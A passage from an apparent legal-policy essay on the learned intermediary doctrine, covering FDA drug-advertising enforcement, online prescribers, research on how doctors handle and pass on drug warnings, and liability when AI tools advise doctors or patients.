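On 9 September 2025 President Trump told federal health officials to make drug advertising more accurate. The FDA announced the same day that it was sending about 100 cease-and-desist letters and thousands of other letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements. It also said it would write a rule to end the adequate-provision route, which it called a loophole.

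The agency continued to send letters about individual advertisements in 2026. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* reports that these letters increasingly concern an advertisement's overall impression. An advertisement that lists every major risk may still mislead people if cheerful pictures and music distract them from the list. Judging the overall impression is a better test than counting the risks mentioned, but it gives officials more room to disagree with the company about what viewers will understand.

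The plan to end the 1997 route has moved more slowly. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (RAPS) reports that the administration included drug advertising in its agenda of planned rules for 2026. In July, *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio* (Coats, 2026) reported that the FDA had classed the change as economically significant, a label for rules with large effects on the economy. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before finalizing such a rule, so an announcement or agenda entry does not itself change what companies must do.

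If the FDA ends the route, television advertising may become too expensive or impractical for many drugs. Experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts* predicted that the change could effectively ban these advertisements, because companies would have to fit so much safety information into each broadcast. They also thought many consumers would struggle to understand the advertisements. The change is meant to tell patients more, but it could produce the sort of long list that worried Kentucky's judges.

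Zywicki (2026) was still attacking the plan in November, in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants the FDA to go further and petitioned it in July for an outright ban, arguing that neither better rules nor stricter enforcement could adequately control the harm. According to *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*, an article in the group's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the United States and New Zealand are the only developed countries that allow such advertising without tight restrictions.

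The FDA's crackdown makes one of the courts' arguments harder to accept. The judges in *White* and *Centocor* relied partly on federal regulation when they played down the need to protect patients from advertising. If misleading advertisements were common enough to justify the crackdown, that regulation was protecting patients less well than the judges supposed. This does not prove that other states should adopt New Jersey's exception, but courts that rely on federal rules should consider whether regulators have been enforcing them.

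A new rule would also matter in New Jersey, where a company gets the presumption only if it complies with federal requirements. If the FDA ended the 1997 route, some broadcasts that now qualify for the presumption might no longer qualify, and New Jersey's exception could become more useful to patients without any new decision from the state's courts.

### When an advertisement leads to an online prescriber

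O'Hern noted another change in a 1999 footnote. He wrote that doctors on the internet were prescribing drugs for patients they had never seen, and that sometimes the learned intermediary owned the pharmacy. The case before him did not involve such doctors, but the footnote now looks more important than much of his discussion of Norplant.

Drug companies can now link their advertising to medical consultations and home delivery, which used to be separate from them. In January 2024 Eli Lilly opened LillyDirect, a website that directs patients to independent online medical services and arranges home delivery of some of its drugs, including the weight-loss injection Zepbound. A patient may see an advertisement, follow a link from the company's website to an online prescriber, and receive the drug at home without visiting a doctor's office. The prescriber can still refuse, and the patient can still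 choose a different doctor.

None of the main advertising cases involved an online prescribing arrangement like this. Gellner, Hamilton and Watts all got their drugs through medical providers in the ordinary way, and Norplant required an operation. Courts could apply the existing rules to an online prescriber in two different ways.

A court might ask only whether the patient had a relationship with a licensed prescriber. The Fifth Circuit took roughly this approach to Norplant, and Green limited his ruling to drugs prescribed within such a relationship. In 2000, a Texas appeals court also applied the doctrine where an advanced practice nurse provided Norplant, because the information still reached the patient through a professional. Under this approach, an online consultation would usually be enough. The approach would give companies a clear rule, but it would also protect a company whose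 partner approved almost every request without looking at the patients' answers.

Under section 6(d), it matters what the company had reason to know about the prescriber. A company usually cannot find out how thousands of unconnected doctors talk to their patients, but it can find out much more about an online service it has chosen to recommend, including what questions the service asks, whether patients speak to a clinician and how often clinicians refuse to prescribe. A drug company that helps set up a route from advertisement to prescription may be in much the same position as Wyeth at the Montana polio clinic.

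Online prescribers are not always poor intermediaries. According to its label, people with a personal or family history of a rare thyroid cancer should not take Zepbound. An online service can include a question about this on every patient's form, while a hurried doctor in an office might forget to ask. An online clinician can also order blood tests, arrange a video call or refer the patient to someone else. A careful online service might protect a patient better than a brief visit to a doctor who already expects to prescribe the drug.

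A form is less useful when the patient does not know which facts matter. A form that asked Vira Carmichael only about blood clots would probably have missed her earlier symptoms, because her doctors had called them flu. The prescriber also needs a way to notice problems after treatment begins, as MacDonald's yearly appointments showed.

An online service also has a stronger financial incentive to keep quiet about a drug's risks if it earns money only when its clinicians prescribe, or if it depends on one drug company for most of its patients. A flat consultation fee, paid whether or not the patient gets the drug, would give the clinician less reason to prescribe. The drug company could also let the service recommend competing drugs or no drug at all.

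Hall's proposed test, which looks at how the drug reaches the patient, therefore suits these arrangements better than a blanket exception for advertised drugs. Under it, a company could advertise Zepbound and rely on an online clinician to warn patients, provided the clinician took a proper history and was free to refuse a prescription. The company would have to warn patients itself if it knew that the clinician merely approved orders. The test would take more work to apply than the Fifth Circuit's, because courts would need evidence about how each service worked. But a company that chose the service should already have much of that evidence in its files.

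## Do doctors read warnings, act on them and pass them on?

The learned intermediary doctrine protects patients only if doctors learn of a drug's risks, consider them when prescribing, and tell patients what they need to know. Courts mostly presume that doctors do all this. Researchers have studied the steps separately, using surveys, prescription records, recorded consultations and actors posing as patients. None of the studies described here follows a single warning all the way from the company to a patient's decision. Together, they suggest that doctors know about well-known dangers, change their prescribing unevenly, and often start a patient on a drug without mentioning side effects.

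### Learning of the warning

When a serious risk is discovered, the drug's maker often writes to doctors. Ryan, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, surveyed 277 general practitioners (GPs) and 219 pharmacists in Ireland about these safety letters. Most GPs (82%) called the letters their main source of important news about drug safety. But of the 198 GPs who remembered receiving letters and acting on them, only 34 said they had acted on every one. Among pharmacists, the figure was 63 out of 151. Some letters don't concern a particular practice's patients, so not acting on every letter isn't necessarily a failure. The survey may also overstate how often GPs act on the letters, because only about 6% replied, and doctors who care about drug safety were probably more likely to do so.

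Doctors who miss a warning letter may still know about the danger. *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate* (Toussi, Bardoulat and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,153 doctors in five European countries who prescribed valproate, an epilepsy drug that can cause birth defects and harm a child's development. After a 2014 safety review, doctors were supposed to get a letter and educational material about these risks. In the summer of 2016, 40% remembered neither. Yet on five key questions about safe use, between 60% and 93% of the doctors who said they had received neither answered correctly, compared with 79% to 98% of those who remembered both. The multiple-choice format may have helped them, and most of the authors worked for drug companies. Still, doctors evidently learn about a well-known danger in other ways, which is a reason not to end a patient's lawsuit merely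 because her doctor never opened the letter.

Doctors know much less about dangers that are new or numerous. *Assessment of Knowledge Regarding Safety Profile, Use, and Boxed Warnings of Fluoroquinolones* asked health professionals in Saudi Arabia to identify eight boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, for this family of antibiotics. Fewer than half recognised even the best-known warning, and only five people (0.9%) recognised all eight. Doctors can look up a drug's warnings instead of memorising them, but they need some reason to look. American doctors do not always get their information from the label. *Physician Awareness and Utilization of Food and Drug Administration (FDA)-Approved Labeling* (Stanek, Sanders and Frueh, 2013) surveyed 10,303 American doctors about genetic tests that can guide prescribing, and 39% said they learned about such tests from drug labels.

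Electronic records can check a new drug against the patient's allergies, test results and other medicines as the doctor prescribes it, and interrupt him with a warning if they find a problem. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

Those rates sound worse than they are, because going ahead with the prescription may be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 alerts about drug interactions at primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of them. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*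 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). A doctor who does so has heeded the warning while still prescribing the drug, though giving the reason does not prove that the monitoring took place.

The other 32% of the Harvard overrides were a real problem. Some exposed patients to heart damage, and others to serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much of the brain chemical serotonin. The override rate doesn't show how many patients were harmed, or whether they would have been worse off without alerts. Randomised trials are better evidence of whether alerts help. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, alerts improved prescribing in eight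 of 13 randomised trials, but only three of the 13 reported what happened to patients. Alerts therefore seem worth having, even though a doctor who dismisses dozens of pointless ones may also dismiss one that matters. The same danger arises when doctors check advice from an AI.

### Changing what they prescribe

Propulsid, the drug Nancy Gellner was taking when she died, is a brand of cisapride. It could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, including the common antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA added these dangers to the boxed warning, and Janssen wrote to health professionals about them. In a December 2000 *JAMA* paper, Walter Smalley and colleagues compared patient records from the year before the change with records from the year after. The records came from two managed-care organisations and one state's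 Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes.

In the first year, 26%, 30% and 60% of cisapride users at the three sites had an illness or were taking another medicine that should have ruled the drug out. In the second year, the figures were 24%, 28% and 58%. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the warning's effect from other changes over those two years, but the share fell by only two percentage points at each site. Gellner got her prescription in May 1999, near the end of the second year. If Janssen was right about her medical history, her doctor made a very common mistake.

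Worst Pills, Best Pills describes another study of cisapride that found a much lower figure. Of 131,485 prescriptions after the warnings began, 3.4% overlapped with a medicine that the label said not to combine with cisapride. That study counted prescriptions instead of patients, and looked only for dangerous combinations of drugs, not for illnesses. In half of the overlapping cases, the same doctor had prescribed both drugs, and so didn't need a fuller history from the patient to know about the other prescription.

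Other warnings have had more effect, especially on new patients. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning for the asthma drug montelukast about depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, followed monthly groups of roughly 600,000 to 750,000 privately insured Americans with asthma. The rate at which patients started the drug fell by nearly 30% immediately after the warning and stayed down. Total use fell only about 5% by the end of 2022, because most existing users continued. The pandemic began in the same month as the warning, but use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the warning is the likelier explanation.

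Insurance records can't show whether the right patients stopped. A patient who had taken montelukast for years without trouble may have had good reason to continue, or nobody may have reconsidered her prescription. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* cites earlier research with the same pattern, in which safety advisories affected new use but not existing use, and doctors monitored patients more closely only for a short time. A short period of closer monitoring would have done little for Carney Love, who needed repeated blood tests.

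Reviews of many warnings have found mixed effects. Ryan and colleagues summarise a 2025 review of 60 studies, which covered 31 European safety letters and 103 changes that regulators wanted. The letters had a strong effect on 29% of these changes and little or none on 23%. An earlier British review found that letters cut prescribing by 47% on average, but much of that came from letters announcing a product's withdrawal from the market. When a letter restricted a drug but left doctors to decide who could still have it, prescribing fell by 34% on average. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, a Scottish study of dementia patients, supports earlier findings that a warning works better if it states clearly what prescribers should do.

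### When doctors react too strongly

Judges in *Carmichael* worried that a frightened patient would refuse a useful drug, but doctors may overreact to warnings too. After the FDA warned about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, its use in Medicaid fell by 38%. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* raises the possibility that the wider fall in prescribing damaged public health. Some people who would have quit with the drug may have kept smoking.

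The most disputed case is the FDA's warning that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. The agency first issued it in 2003, soon put it in a box on the label, and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely. Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 with the soundest designs. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors watched patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people got less mental health care. Suicides then rose markedly, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

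Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, had already defended the warning. They point out that the FDA acted on trials in which young people taking antidepressants had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those taking a placebo, and they think the research blaming the warning for later suicides is weak. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, likewise argue that critics of the warning cited population studies misleadingly. These studies compare trends in prescribing and suicide, so they cannot show that the young people who died had gone without treatment.

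Soumerai and colleagues answer part of this criticism by leaving out the weakest designs. I think the evidence that care declined is fairly strong, and the evidence that the decline caused suicides is weaker. The warning could also have been accurate and still done harm. The FDA asked for closer monitoring, which depends on a doctor's attention to one patient, and apparently got less treatment instead, which is awkward for the doctrine. Doctors may not be solely responsible, because the dispute reached the international media and some families may have refused treatment before any doctor could discuss it with them.

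### Telling the patient

Doctors' own accounts of what they tell patients are much more encouraging than recordings of ordinary consultations. In the valproate survey, 92% said they always informed women about the risks in pregnancy.

Tarn, Heritage and colleagues (2006), in *Physician Communication When Prescribing New Medications*, analysed recordings of 185 visits to 45 doctors in Sacramento, California, in 1999. The doctors prescribed 243 new drugs and explained the purpose of 87% of them, but mentioned adverse effects for only 35%. The recordings are good evidence of what doctors said during those visits, but they leave out what doctors said at other visits and what pharmacists added.

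Ho, Campos and Tarn (2021), in *Post-Visit Patient Understanding About Newly Prescribed Medications*, compared similar recordings from 2009 and 2010 with forms that patients filled in straight after the visit. The 81 patients, all aged 50 or over, had received 111 new drugs, and their doctors had mentioned side effects for 44% of them. That may be higher than usual, because some of the doctors had attended a training session on this subject. When the doctor said nothing about side effects, patients wrote that the drug had none in 34 of 62 cases. When the doctor did mention them, patients still wrote this in 11 of 49. One doctor had told a patient to be careful about her kidneys without calling kidney damage a side effect.

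The sample is small, and patients whose doctors raised the subject may have differed in other ways from those whose doctors did not. But many patients took their doctor's silence as reassurance, even though most were well educated and all could consult their written information while answering. A doctor who skips the subject may leave a patient with a false belief. Both sets of recordings are old and come from California, so the rates today could be better or worse.

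Even doctors who discuss side effects may not choose the ones their patients care about. In *Do physicians communicate the adverse effects of medications* (Tarn, Wenger and colleagues, 2014), 100 doctors listed the side effects they usually mention when prescribing an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug. Separately, 178 people, nearly all older, read about such a drug and picked up to three side effects they most wanted to hear about. Cough was on 89% of the doctors' lists, but only 4% of the 178 people chose it. Their most popular choices were kidney failure (37%) and chest pain (31%), which the table they had read described as affecting fewer than 1% of users.

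The doctors mostly named problems that they could manage or that a patient should look out for, which are not necessarily the material risks that informed consent requires them to disclose. Doctors may also leave out doubts about the evidence. In a national American survey, *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, specialists said they relied heavily on FDA approval but tended not to discuss some important limits of the studies behind it.

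Doctors tell patients much more when they have more time and help. *Talking about treatment benefits, harms, and what matters to patients* analyses 39 recorded consultations about radiotherapy. They lasted 45 minutes on average, and clinicians mentioned a median of eight side effects. After about half of them, a nurse returned to ask what the patient remembered about side effects. Few patients prescribed blood-pressure tablets get a consultation this long or this kind of follow-up.

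Training helps too. In *A simulation-based module in pharmacology education reveals and addresses medical students' deficits*, only two of 38 medical students mentioned adverse effects when they had to explain a new drug without preparation. After a short guided discussion with other students, 37 did. The test came too soon afterwards to show whether the habit lasts. Practising doctors also improved after a short session, according to UCLA Health's *Simple intervention helps doctors communicate better when prescribing medications*, although the researchers did not know whether the extra minutes spent discussing medications came at the expense of other subjects.

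In lawsuits like Himes's, the recordings give some reason to doubt a doctor who testifies that he would have passed a warning on. But if courts became more sceptical of such testimony, patients would find it harder to prove their cases, and a company that had warned doctors badly would benefit from doctors' habit of saying little.

### Judging independently

The doctrine also assumes that the prescription reflects the doctor's own judgment. Kravitz and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, tested this by sending actors, unannounced, to 152 primary-care doctors in California and New York State. Over 298 visits, the actors described either major depression or an adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by events. The researchers randomly assigned them to ask for the antidepressant Paxil by name, to ask about antidepressants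 in general, or to ask for nothing. This is how often they left with a prescription for an antidepressant:

| Request | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |
| Antidepressants in general | 76% | 39% |
| None | 31% | 10% |

The researchers assigned the requests at random, so they can be confident that the requests caused the differences. Doctors who heard no request were three times as likely to prescribe for major depression as for the milder condition, adjustment disorder. When the actor named Paxil, doctors prescribed about equally often for both, so the request removed a distinction they would otherwise have made. Worst Pills, Best Pills adds that when actors portraying adjustment disorder asked for Paxil, about two-thirds of the prescriptions they received were for that drug. None of the actors who described the same symptoms without making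 a request got Paxil.

Requests also did some good. Among actors playing patients with major depression, 98% of those who asked about medicine in general got at least minimally acceptable care, such as a drug, a referral or an early follow-up visit, compared with 56% of those who asked for nothing. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) describes a follow-up analysis in which general requests also led to a fuller evaluation than naming a brand or saying nothing, and made doctors more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts. An open question seems to make a doctor think, as supporters of patient leaflets hope, while naming a brand is more likely to get the patient that brand.

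The trial covered one kind of drug and a first visit, and only 53% to 61% of the doctors the researchers approached agreed to take part. *Does DTC advertising affect physician prescribing habits?*, a short evidence review from 2010, links advertising to more prescriptions for allergies and high cholesterol but to no change for high blood pressure. Kravitz and colleagues also didn't test O'Hern's example of the diabetic patient who asks for a drug that is especially dangerous for her. Doctors who prescribe Paxil because a patient asks for it might still refuse to prescribe a drug that could kill the patient.

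Drug companies also influence doctors with money. American doctors receive more than $2 billion a year in personal payments from drug and device makers, mostly as meals, travel and fees, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (2023). Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, matched payment records to 725,169 people who prescribed drugs under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. In 2013, 47% of them had received a payment. The median was only $138, but larger payments were associated with more expensive prescribing. Hartung, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *Industry Payments to Physician Specialists Who Prescribe Repository Corticotropin*, studied 235 specialists who often prescribed one costly hormone drug and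 found that its maker had paid 88% of them.

Figures like these do not show that payments change prescribing, because a company may choose to pay doctors who already like its product. The 2023 cancer study cites several others designed to separate cause from coincidence, and these strongly suggest that payments do have an effect. However, most of the research concerns choices between similar drugs, so it does not show that patients come to harm. It also does not show whether doctors who take money say less about risks. Nearly all doctors still have less to gain than a manufacturer does from playing down a danger, but they are less independent of manufacturers than courts tend to assume.

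### What patients learn from a direct warning

A doctor who mentions side effects for fewer than half of new drugs should be judged as an intermediary against what patients would learn without him. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of leaflets and labels that regulators had required or endorsed, and the results are not much better than the doctor's.

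In the United States, the FDA requires leaflets called Medication Guides for some prescription drugs. An audit of 185 of them found an average length of 1,923 words and rated only one suitable for patients. When researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, the average score was 53%, and people who read poorly scored about 24 points lower. In 66 assessments of these guides that companies and others submitted to the FDA, an average of 64% of patients knew the drug's main risk, and only 20 assessments reached the 80% target.

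Some of these problems are easy to fix. In a trial with 1,397 adults, people understood a one-page leaflet better than a four-page guide, although they were no better at applying the information to a decision. People also judge risk better from numbers than from words. Patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, thought on average that a "common" side effect would affect 34% of users, but only 8% when they saw the equivalent number. For a "rare" side effect, the estimates were 18% and 2%. Rheingold's fear that warnings alarm people therefore has some basis, but part of the alarm comes from vague wording that a company could replace.

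A Swedish evaluation of 30 leaflets found that people had particular trouble with interactions and with conditions that rule out a drug, which are the subjects high-risk patients need help with. A trial label for a non-prescription contraceptive pill did better. Of 163 people, 89% understood that anyone who had had a blood clot should not take the pill.

Patients learn little more about a drug's risks when companies make those risks stand out in advertisements. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* describes an experiment in which people who saw a heartburn drug's risks presented more prominently on a website remembered only slightly more of them.

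None of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed showed that leaflets reduce medication errors or injuries. Hardly any researchers had tried to measure this, so the lack of such findings is not evidence that leaflets fail. But critics of the doctrine still have no proof that direct warnings make patients safer.

The figures don't show that leaflets inform patients better than doctors do, even though 64% of patients knew a drug's main risk and doctors mentioned side effects for 35% or 44% of drugs. Medication Guides accompany drugs with serious known dangers, and some of those patients must have learned about the risk from their doctors. The comparison also leaves out screening. Doctors in the Harvard practices accepted 40% of alerts about interactions. Few patients could have done this for themselves with a leaflet, so for screening, even a rather unreliable doctor is probably better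 than none.

Doctors and leaflets together inform more patients than either would alone. If a doctor tells 44% of patients about a risk and a leaflet informs half of the rest, 72% learn about it. The leaflet figure is invented, and in practice leaflets might miss more of the patients whom doctors do not tell, since patients who ask few questions may also read few leaflets.

### Changing the rule, the leaflet or the visit

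Telling the patient (*c* in the causal-chain formula) is the weakest step, and it matters most under *Himes*. Screening is the second weakest, particularly for people who already take a drug when a new warning appears. Doctors are more reliable at learning about a danger, provided it is well known.

These findings are a weak reason to abandon the rule. Direct warnings are least effective for information that depends on a patient's circumstances, which is the information doctors are most useful for. The evidence supports adding a short leaflet that uses numbers and has been tested on patients. European rules already require companies to consult the kind of people who will read the leaflet.

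It is less clear whether courts should enforce such a requirement. The Medication Guides show that FDA approval does not make a leaflet readable. Liability would improve leaflets only if courts rewarded clarity instead of length. A company that had to show that most patients understood the main danger would have a reason to cut the other 1,900 words. A regulator could set the same test without changing the doctrine, which seems a safer way to start.

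Doctors' working conditions probably need to change more than their legal duties. The law of informed consent already required doctors to disclose material risks when Tarn and colleagues made their recordings. Among the Irish GPs, 35% named lack of time as the main obstacle to acting on safety letters. 93% wanted alerts in patients' records at the point of prescribing, and 83% would accept remote help from a pharmacist or another doctor. Pharmacists were also more likely than GPs to contact patients about a letter's recommendations (33% against 12%). American courts that extend the doctrine to pharmacists therefore excuse them from warning patients, though they may be quite well placed to do so.

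Evidence about doctors in general should not by itself oblige a company to warn patients under section 6(d), because a doctor who forgets to mention a side effect is still in a position to reduce the risk. But if a company learned that a quarter or more of the patients taking a particular drug had a condition ruling it out, a year after it had written to their doctors, it could hardly go on assuming that doctors were controlling the danger. It might have to warn patients as well, or restrict who could get the drug. Janssen eventually restricted cisapride in July 2000, when it ended ordinary sales and kept the drug only for patients who met fixed criteria and whom other treatments had not helped. By the end of 1999, there had been 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms in people taking cisapride, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*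 (2000).

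## Does the rule hold when AI advises the doctor or the patient?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied the learned intermediary doctrine to an AI tool. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable for such tools "mostly because they have not been asked to yet." For now, lawyers have to reason from cases about drugs and devices.

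*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes two main routes by which AI advice reaches a patient. In the first, a doctor uses the AI, perhaps through software in the patient's electronic record that flags dangerous drug combinations or suggests a dose. The doctor still decides, so the developer may be able to meet its duty by warning the doctor. In the second, the patient asks a chatbot and no doctor sees the answer, so the developer has no intermediary to warn. The paper briefly mentions a third route, in which an AI system renews prescriptions as part of a pilot in Utah.

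In all these cases, the AI is a possible source of injury, and its developer is in the same position as the drug makers Parke-Davis and Wyeth once were. The doctrine affects only failure-to-warn claims. An injured patient might also allege that the developer designed the system badly, and a good warning to her doctor would not usually defeat that claim.

### When a doctor uses the AI

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) opens its argument with an invented patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a blood creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. A hospital's language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day. It wrongly reports that the patient does not qualify for a lower dose, and it cites guideline text that does not exist. Apixaban's label halves the dose for anyone who meets at least two of three conditions, and this patient meets all three: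 an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. The busy doctor finds the recommendation convincing and approves it, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

Xu argues that the doctrine assumes doctors are well placed to check what a manufacturer tells them. If a model produces a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence, the developer is better placed than a hurried clinician to detect the fabrication. Xu also points to research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when their own check should have caught an error.

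The apixaban case only partly supports this. The doctor needed three numbers from the patient's record and one rule from the label, while the developer never saw the patient or the recommendation. But the developer could have tested the model on thousands of similar cases, or made the software compare every dose with the label before displaying it. The developer can therefore reduce fabrications much more easily than doctors can, though a doctor may be the only person able to catch a particular one. That is a good reason to let patients sue over the design, regardless of what the developer told the doctor.

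Some AI systems give a doctor much less to check. A program might estimate a patient's risk from a scan without giving any reasons, and its developer may not be able to supply them either. Etkin and Joralemon cite Tschider's *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025), which questions whether a doctor can meaningfully mediate when she cannot see the system's reasoning. Winston & Strawn, a law firm that defends manufacturers, concedes in *A New Intermediary* (2025) that with traditional AI systems, neither doctors nor manufacturers can show how the AI reaches its conclusions.

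Opacity alone cannot disqualify the doctor as a learned intermediary, though. Psychiatrists do not fully understand how electroconvulsive therapy works, but they can still fill the role because they can know what it does to patients. A doctor can use a product without understanding its mechanism if he knows when it is likely to fail and can recognise the patients at risk.

A drug's risks often depend on facts about the patient that a doctor can find out, such as kidney function, but an AI's errors may not. Suppose an AI tool recommends doses for 1,000 patients and gets 20 of them wrong. If 15 of those errors are among the 50 infants in the group, a warning about infants lets doctors catch most of the errors by checking 50 recommendations. If the errors affect patients with nothing visible in common, the developer can warn only that 2% of recommendations are wrong. Doctors then have to check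 all 1,000 or accept that some patients will get the wrong dose.

This distinction helps in judging the defence side's replies that the doctor remains free to disagree and that a developer can disclose the tool's limits. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* (2020), an early example, advised companies to state clearly in their warnings, instructions and marketing that a doctor should review every AI decision and should not trust the machine's judgment over his own. The law firm also warned that a company whose AI bypassed doctors might lose the learned intermediary defence.

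Disclosing a model's limits is a good reply if the disclosure is specific. Xu notes that children are under-represented in the data used to train these models, which a developer can disclose and a doctor can act on. But an instruction to review everything doesn't help a doctor decide where to look, and it gives the developer a defence for almost no effort.

A doctor's freedom to disagree with an AI tool is worth less if he has no independent grounds for disagreeing. Disagreeing may also become legally risky. Etkin and Joralemon report that legal scholars have argued that, as these tools improve, failing to consult one could become malpractice. A doctor who consulted a highly accurate tool and then overruled it might also have to justify that decision.

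Winston & Strawn suggest that AI could strengthen the doctrine, because a doctor and an AI that make the same recommendation give the patient more assurance than a doctor alone. That is true if they reach their conclusions separately, but a doctor who reads the AI's answer before agreeing with it adds less assurance. Bexis predicted in 2018 that if the answer is wrong, the doctor will be tempted to blame the machine. The developer will presumably blame the doctor, and the patient will have to prove her case against at least one of them.

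### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to review

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, but a 2016 statute exempts certain programs that help health professionals make decisions. The agency revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to Xu, one condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he does not have to rely primarily on the software's output. Software that doesn't qualify can still be sold, but its developer may have to go through the FDA's process for medical devices.

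For apixaban, a reviewable basis would be the patient's age, weight and creatinine level, together with the label's dosing rule. A doctor could check all of that in a minute. Xu thinks language models fail the test, for three reasons:

- The real basis for an answer is a long series of probability calculations, which no doctor can inspect. An explanation that the model writes afterwards is just another output.
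- A citation may be false, or it may be real but not support the claim.
- The software usually presents one confident recommendation and hides how uncertain it is.

The standard in the first objection is too high. A doctor who reviews a colleague's advice checks the facts and the published evidence, and has no access to what went on in the colleague's brain. The second objection is more serious, because checking every source could take longer than working out the dose without the software. A developer could partly answer the third objection by showing the uncertainty, if the model's estimates of it are reliable.

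The guidance defines which software is exempt from regulation, and courts do not have to use it to decide who pays for an injury. But both the exemption and the doctrine depend on the doctor's review. A developer might avoid FDA scrutiny because a doctor could check the output, then avoid liability for a poor warning to patients because a doctor was supposed to check it. If doctors rarely check it, neither the FDA nor the courts have protected the patient. Tschider argues that even when the FDA does regulate AI, its oversight may not make injuries much less likely, and that courts that defer to the FDA and to doctors' expertise will deny more injured patients fair compensation.

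FDA approval can also block lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. Bexis expected this defence to protect many makers of AI devices, and perhaps all of them. So far few have been able to use it, because most AI devices have reached the market through a quicker procedure that checks whether they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court held that this kind of clearance did not block the injured patient's claims.

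### When the patient asks the AI

About one in three American adults had consulted a chatbot for health information in the previous year, according to a 2026 poll that Etkin and Joralemon cite. In an earlier survey of 2,406 adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for this purpose, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of its answers. In a study published in 2024, researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the Covid drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a blood-pressure medicine. It answered that the two did not interact, although the combination can make blood pressure dangerously low. Nearly three-quarters of its answers in the study were incomplete or wrong. Today's models are much more capable, so that error rate is a poor guide to theirs.

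A chatbot's developer has nobody to warn except the patient, much as Wyeth had nobody at the Montana polio clinic who would judge whether Glynn Davis needed the vaccine. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the reason for shielding the developer disappears, though they consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory applies. Developers typically give a general notice that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Lanphear, a lawyer at the defence firm Reed Smith, expects patients to argue that this notice is inadequate when the product invites them to upload their medical records and ask about their symptoms. They could cite what Pierce said about promotion in *Love v. Wolf*.

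Lanphear thinks causation may be the developer's strongest defence. The patient may already have been ill, consulted other sources or put off seeing a doctor, and the chatbot's answer depends partly on what she typed. These are fair points, but the last can also count against the developer. Vira Carmichael did not know that her old chest pains mattered, and a developer that sells personal medical advice can design its chatbot to ask about past symptoms.

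Many people who use chatbots also have a doctor, who may not know what the chatbot has advised. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask. American accreditation standards already call for clinicians to ask what a patient is taking, including supplements and herbal remedies. A patient may not mention that they have stopped a prescribed drug, or are thinking of starting one, on a chatbot's advice. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

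The extra question takes very little time, and doctors should ask it. But a doctor who asks it should not count as a learned intermediary for the chatbot's developer. The developer did not warn the doctor or arrange for him to review the chatbot's answer, and the patient may have acted on that answer weeks before her appointment.

### Is the software a product?

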